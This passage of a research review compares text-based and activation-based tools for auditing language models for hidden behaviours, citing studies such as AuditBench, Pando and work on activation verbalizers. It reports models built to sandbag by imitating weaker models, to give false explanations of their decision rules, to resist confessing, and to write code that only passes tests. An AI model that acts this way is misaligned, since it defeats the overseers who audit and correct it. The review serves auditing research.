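|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text | 35.5% |
| Other ways of sampling text | Text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing varied inputs | Text | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Activation tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with either of two text tools.

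A tool can reveal relevant evidence and still score low, because the agent may not make good use of it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The hidden behaviour was writing code that only passes the tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

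Text-based methods have also done well at finding differences between two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a method using a language model to describe those differences performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

Output-only detection can fail badly when someone designs a model to evade it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that deliberately underperformed and escaped detection by imitating weaker models. Probes showed promise, but the auditors had trouble calibrating and validating them, so they couldn't fully trust the results. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration on the relevant task was enough to restore the hidden abilities.

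### Explanations as a rival source

An auditor who can ask a model why it made a decision may not need its activations. If a study doesn't control for this, a tool may seem to reveal information from inside the model when it has only helped the auditor get what the model would have said anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule accurately, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain it.

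An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others:

| What the auditor had | No explanation training | Accurate explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus the best gradient tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus a sparse-autoencoder tool | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

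Gradient tools, which require access to the weights, estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. They were the only internal tools that reliably helped. The others mostly reflected what information was in the input, whether or not the rule used it.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy with W exceeds the best without it by at most

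√( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ),

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about Y once the auditor has everything else. If W provides 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. If it only repeats what the decisions and explanation already reveal, it adds nothing, however impressive its output looks.

### Tools that turn activations into words

Some newer tools use one language model to describe the activations of another. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, such a model identified a secret word from the activations of another model, which had learned to give hints about the word without ever saying it.

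A fluent description of a model's activations may have little to do with the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if inspecting a model's internals reveals it and querying the model does not. They tested two kinds of tool that use a model to describe activations in words. The test questions came from earlier studies, and one task was to name a country's currency from activations produced by a text about that country. As a control, they gave the describing model the text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the describing model and the model being described, the better tool and the control each scored .64 on average. With Ministral 8B, the tool scored .61 and the control .68.

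They then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction matched or beat the better tool on four of the six kinds of question. A describing model could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that this possibility makes such tools hard to evaluate. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small model trained to reconstruct text read the activations of larger models and outperformed describing tools matched to those models.

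To find out which model's knowledge the descriptions contain, Li and colleagues invented people and taught facts about them to the target model only. The better tool named the right country 72% of the time when the facts matched what the names suggested. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries.

In the reverse test, the describing model had learned invented facts that the target had not. A faithful tool should have failed to give the invented answers, but the better tool gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing among the ten or fewer possible answers could explain the lowest rate but not the highest.

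The zeros are harder to interpret because the target's activations may not have contained much for the tools to describe. In a version of the test with fewer possible answers, a probe on those activations got only 18% to 38% right.

Natural language autoencoders provide a way to check descriptions of activations. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, one model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description kept much of the original information. But the input text determines the activation, so a description that merely restates the text could also produce a good reconstruction.

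### What a claim of privileged information needs

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or, as a control, those of another model that had been given the same question. On the full sets of questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage.

The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question is hard for both models. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in maths. They attribute the advantage on facts to differences in what each model remembers.

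The advantage may be inflated because, on those questions, any information in the second model's states about its own success leads to the wrong prediction. But this would happen only if hidden states contain information specific to each model, so the result is still evidence that they do.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions after controlling for difficulty, but still helped separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

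Suppose a tool reads a model's activations after the ten messages about the aunt and reports that the model now represents knuckle-cracking as a cause of arthritis. The observer should first give the transcript alone to the model that writes the tool's reports. If it produces the same report, the activations may have added nothing. The observer should then apply the tool to a second model that has read the same messages but still rejects the claim when planning a patient's treatment. If the report stays the same, the tool is probably summarising the messages. If the report changes, the observer still has to check whether better questions or the output probabilities would have revealed the same difference between the models.

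### From planted secrets to ordinary training

How easily a tool finds a planted behaviour depends on how the researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but activation tools still succeeded far more often on models trained with some methods than with others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to find when models had learned them by imitating another model's replies.

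Cywiński and colleagues saw the same problem in an earlier version of their study. Activation tools were unrealistically effective on the models with a secret word until the researchers added ten unrelated conversations to the training data for every example that taught the secret.

Planting a behaviour can also make text-based methods look more effective than they are. In *AuditBench*, the best text tool, which has the model continue a piece of text, found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents describing it. In models trained on examples and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A goal that arises in ordinary training may have no document describing it, so the 58% success rate is a poor guide to how often text would reveal such a goal.

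Whether internal tools help also depends on the kind of secret. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its success rate on age bias by 21 percentage points. The agent's success with text alone had a correlation of .79 with how often a model mentioned its bias.

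The evidence on facts and logic is less artificial, because nobody planted those gaps. Villuri and colleagues found the misplaced threshold even in the 0.6B model that had not been trained to follow instructions. But these tests have known answers, whereas an auditor looking for an unplanned objective doesn't know whether one exists. If a tool finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether it missed an objective or there was none.
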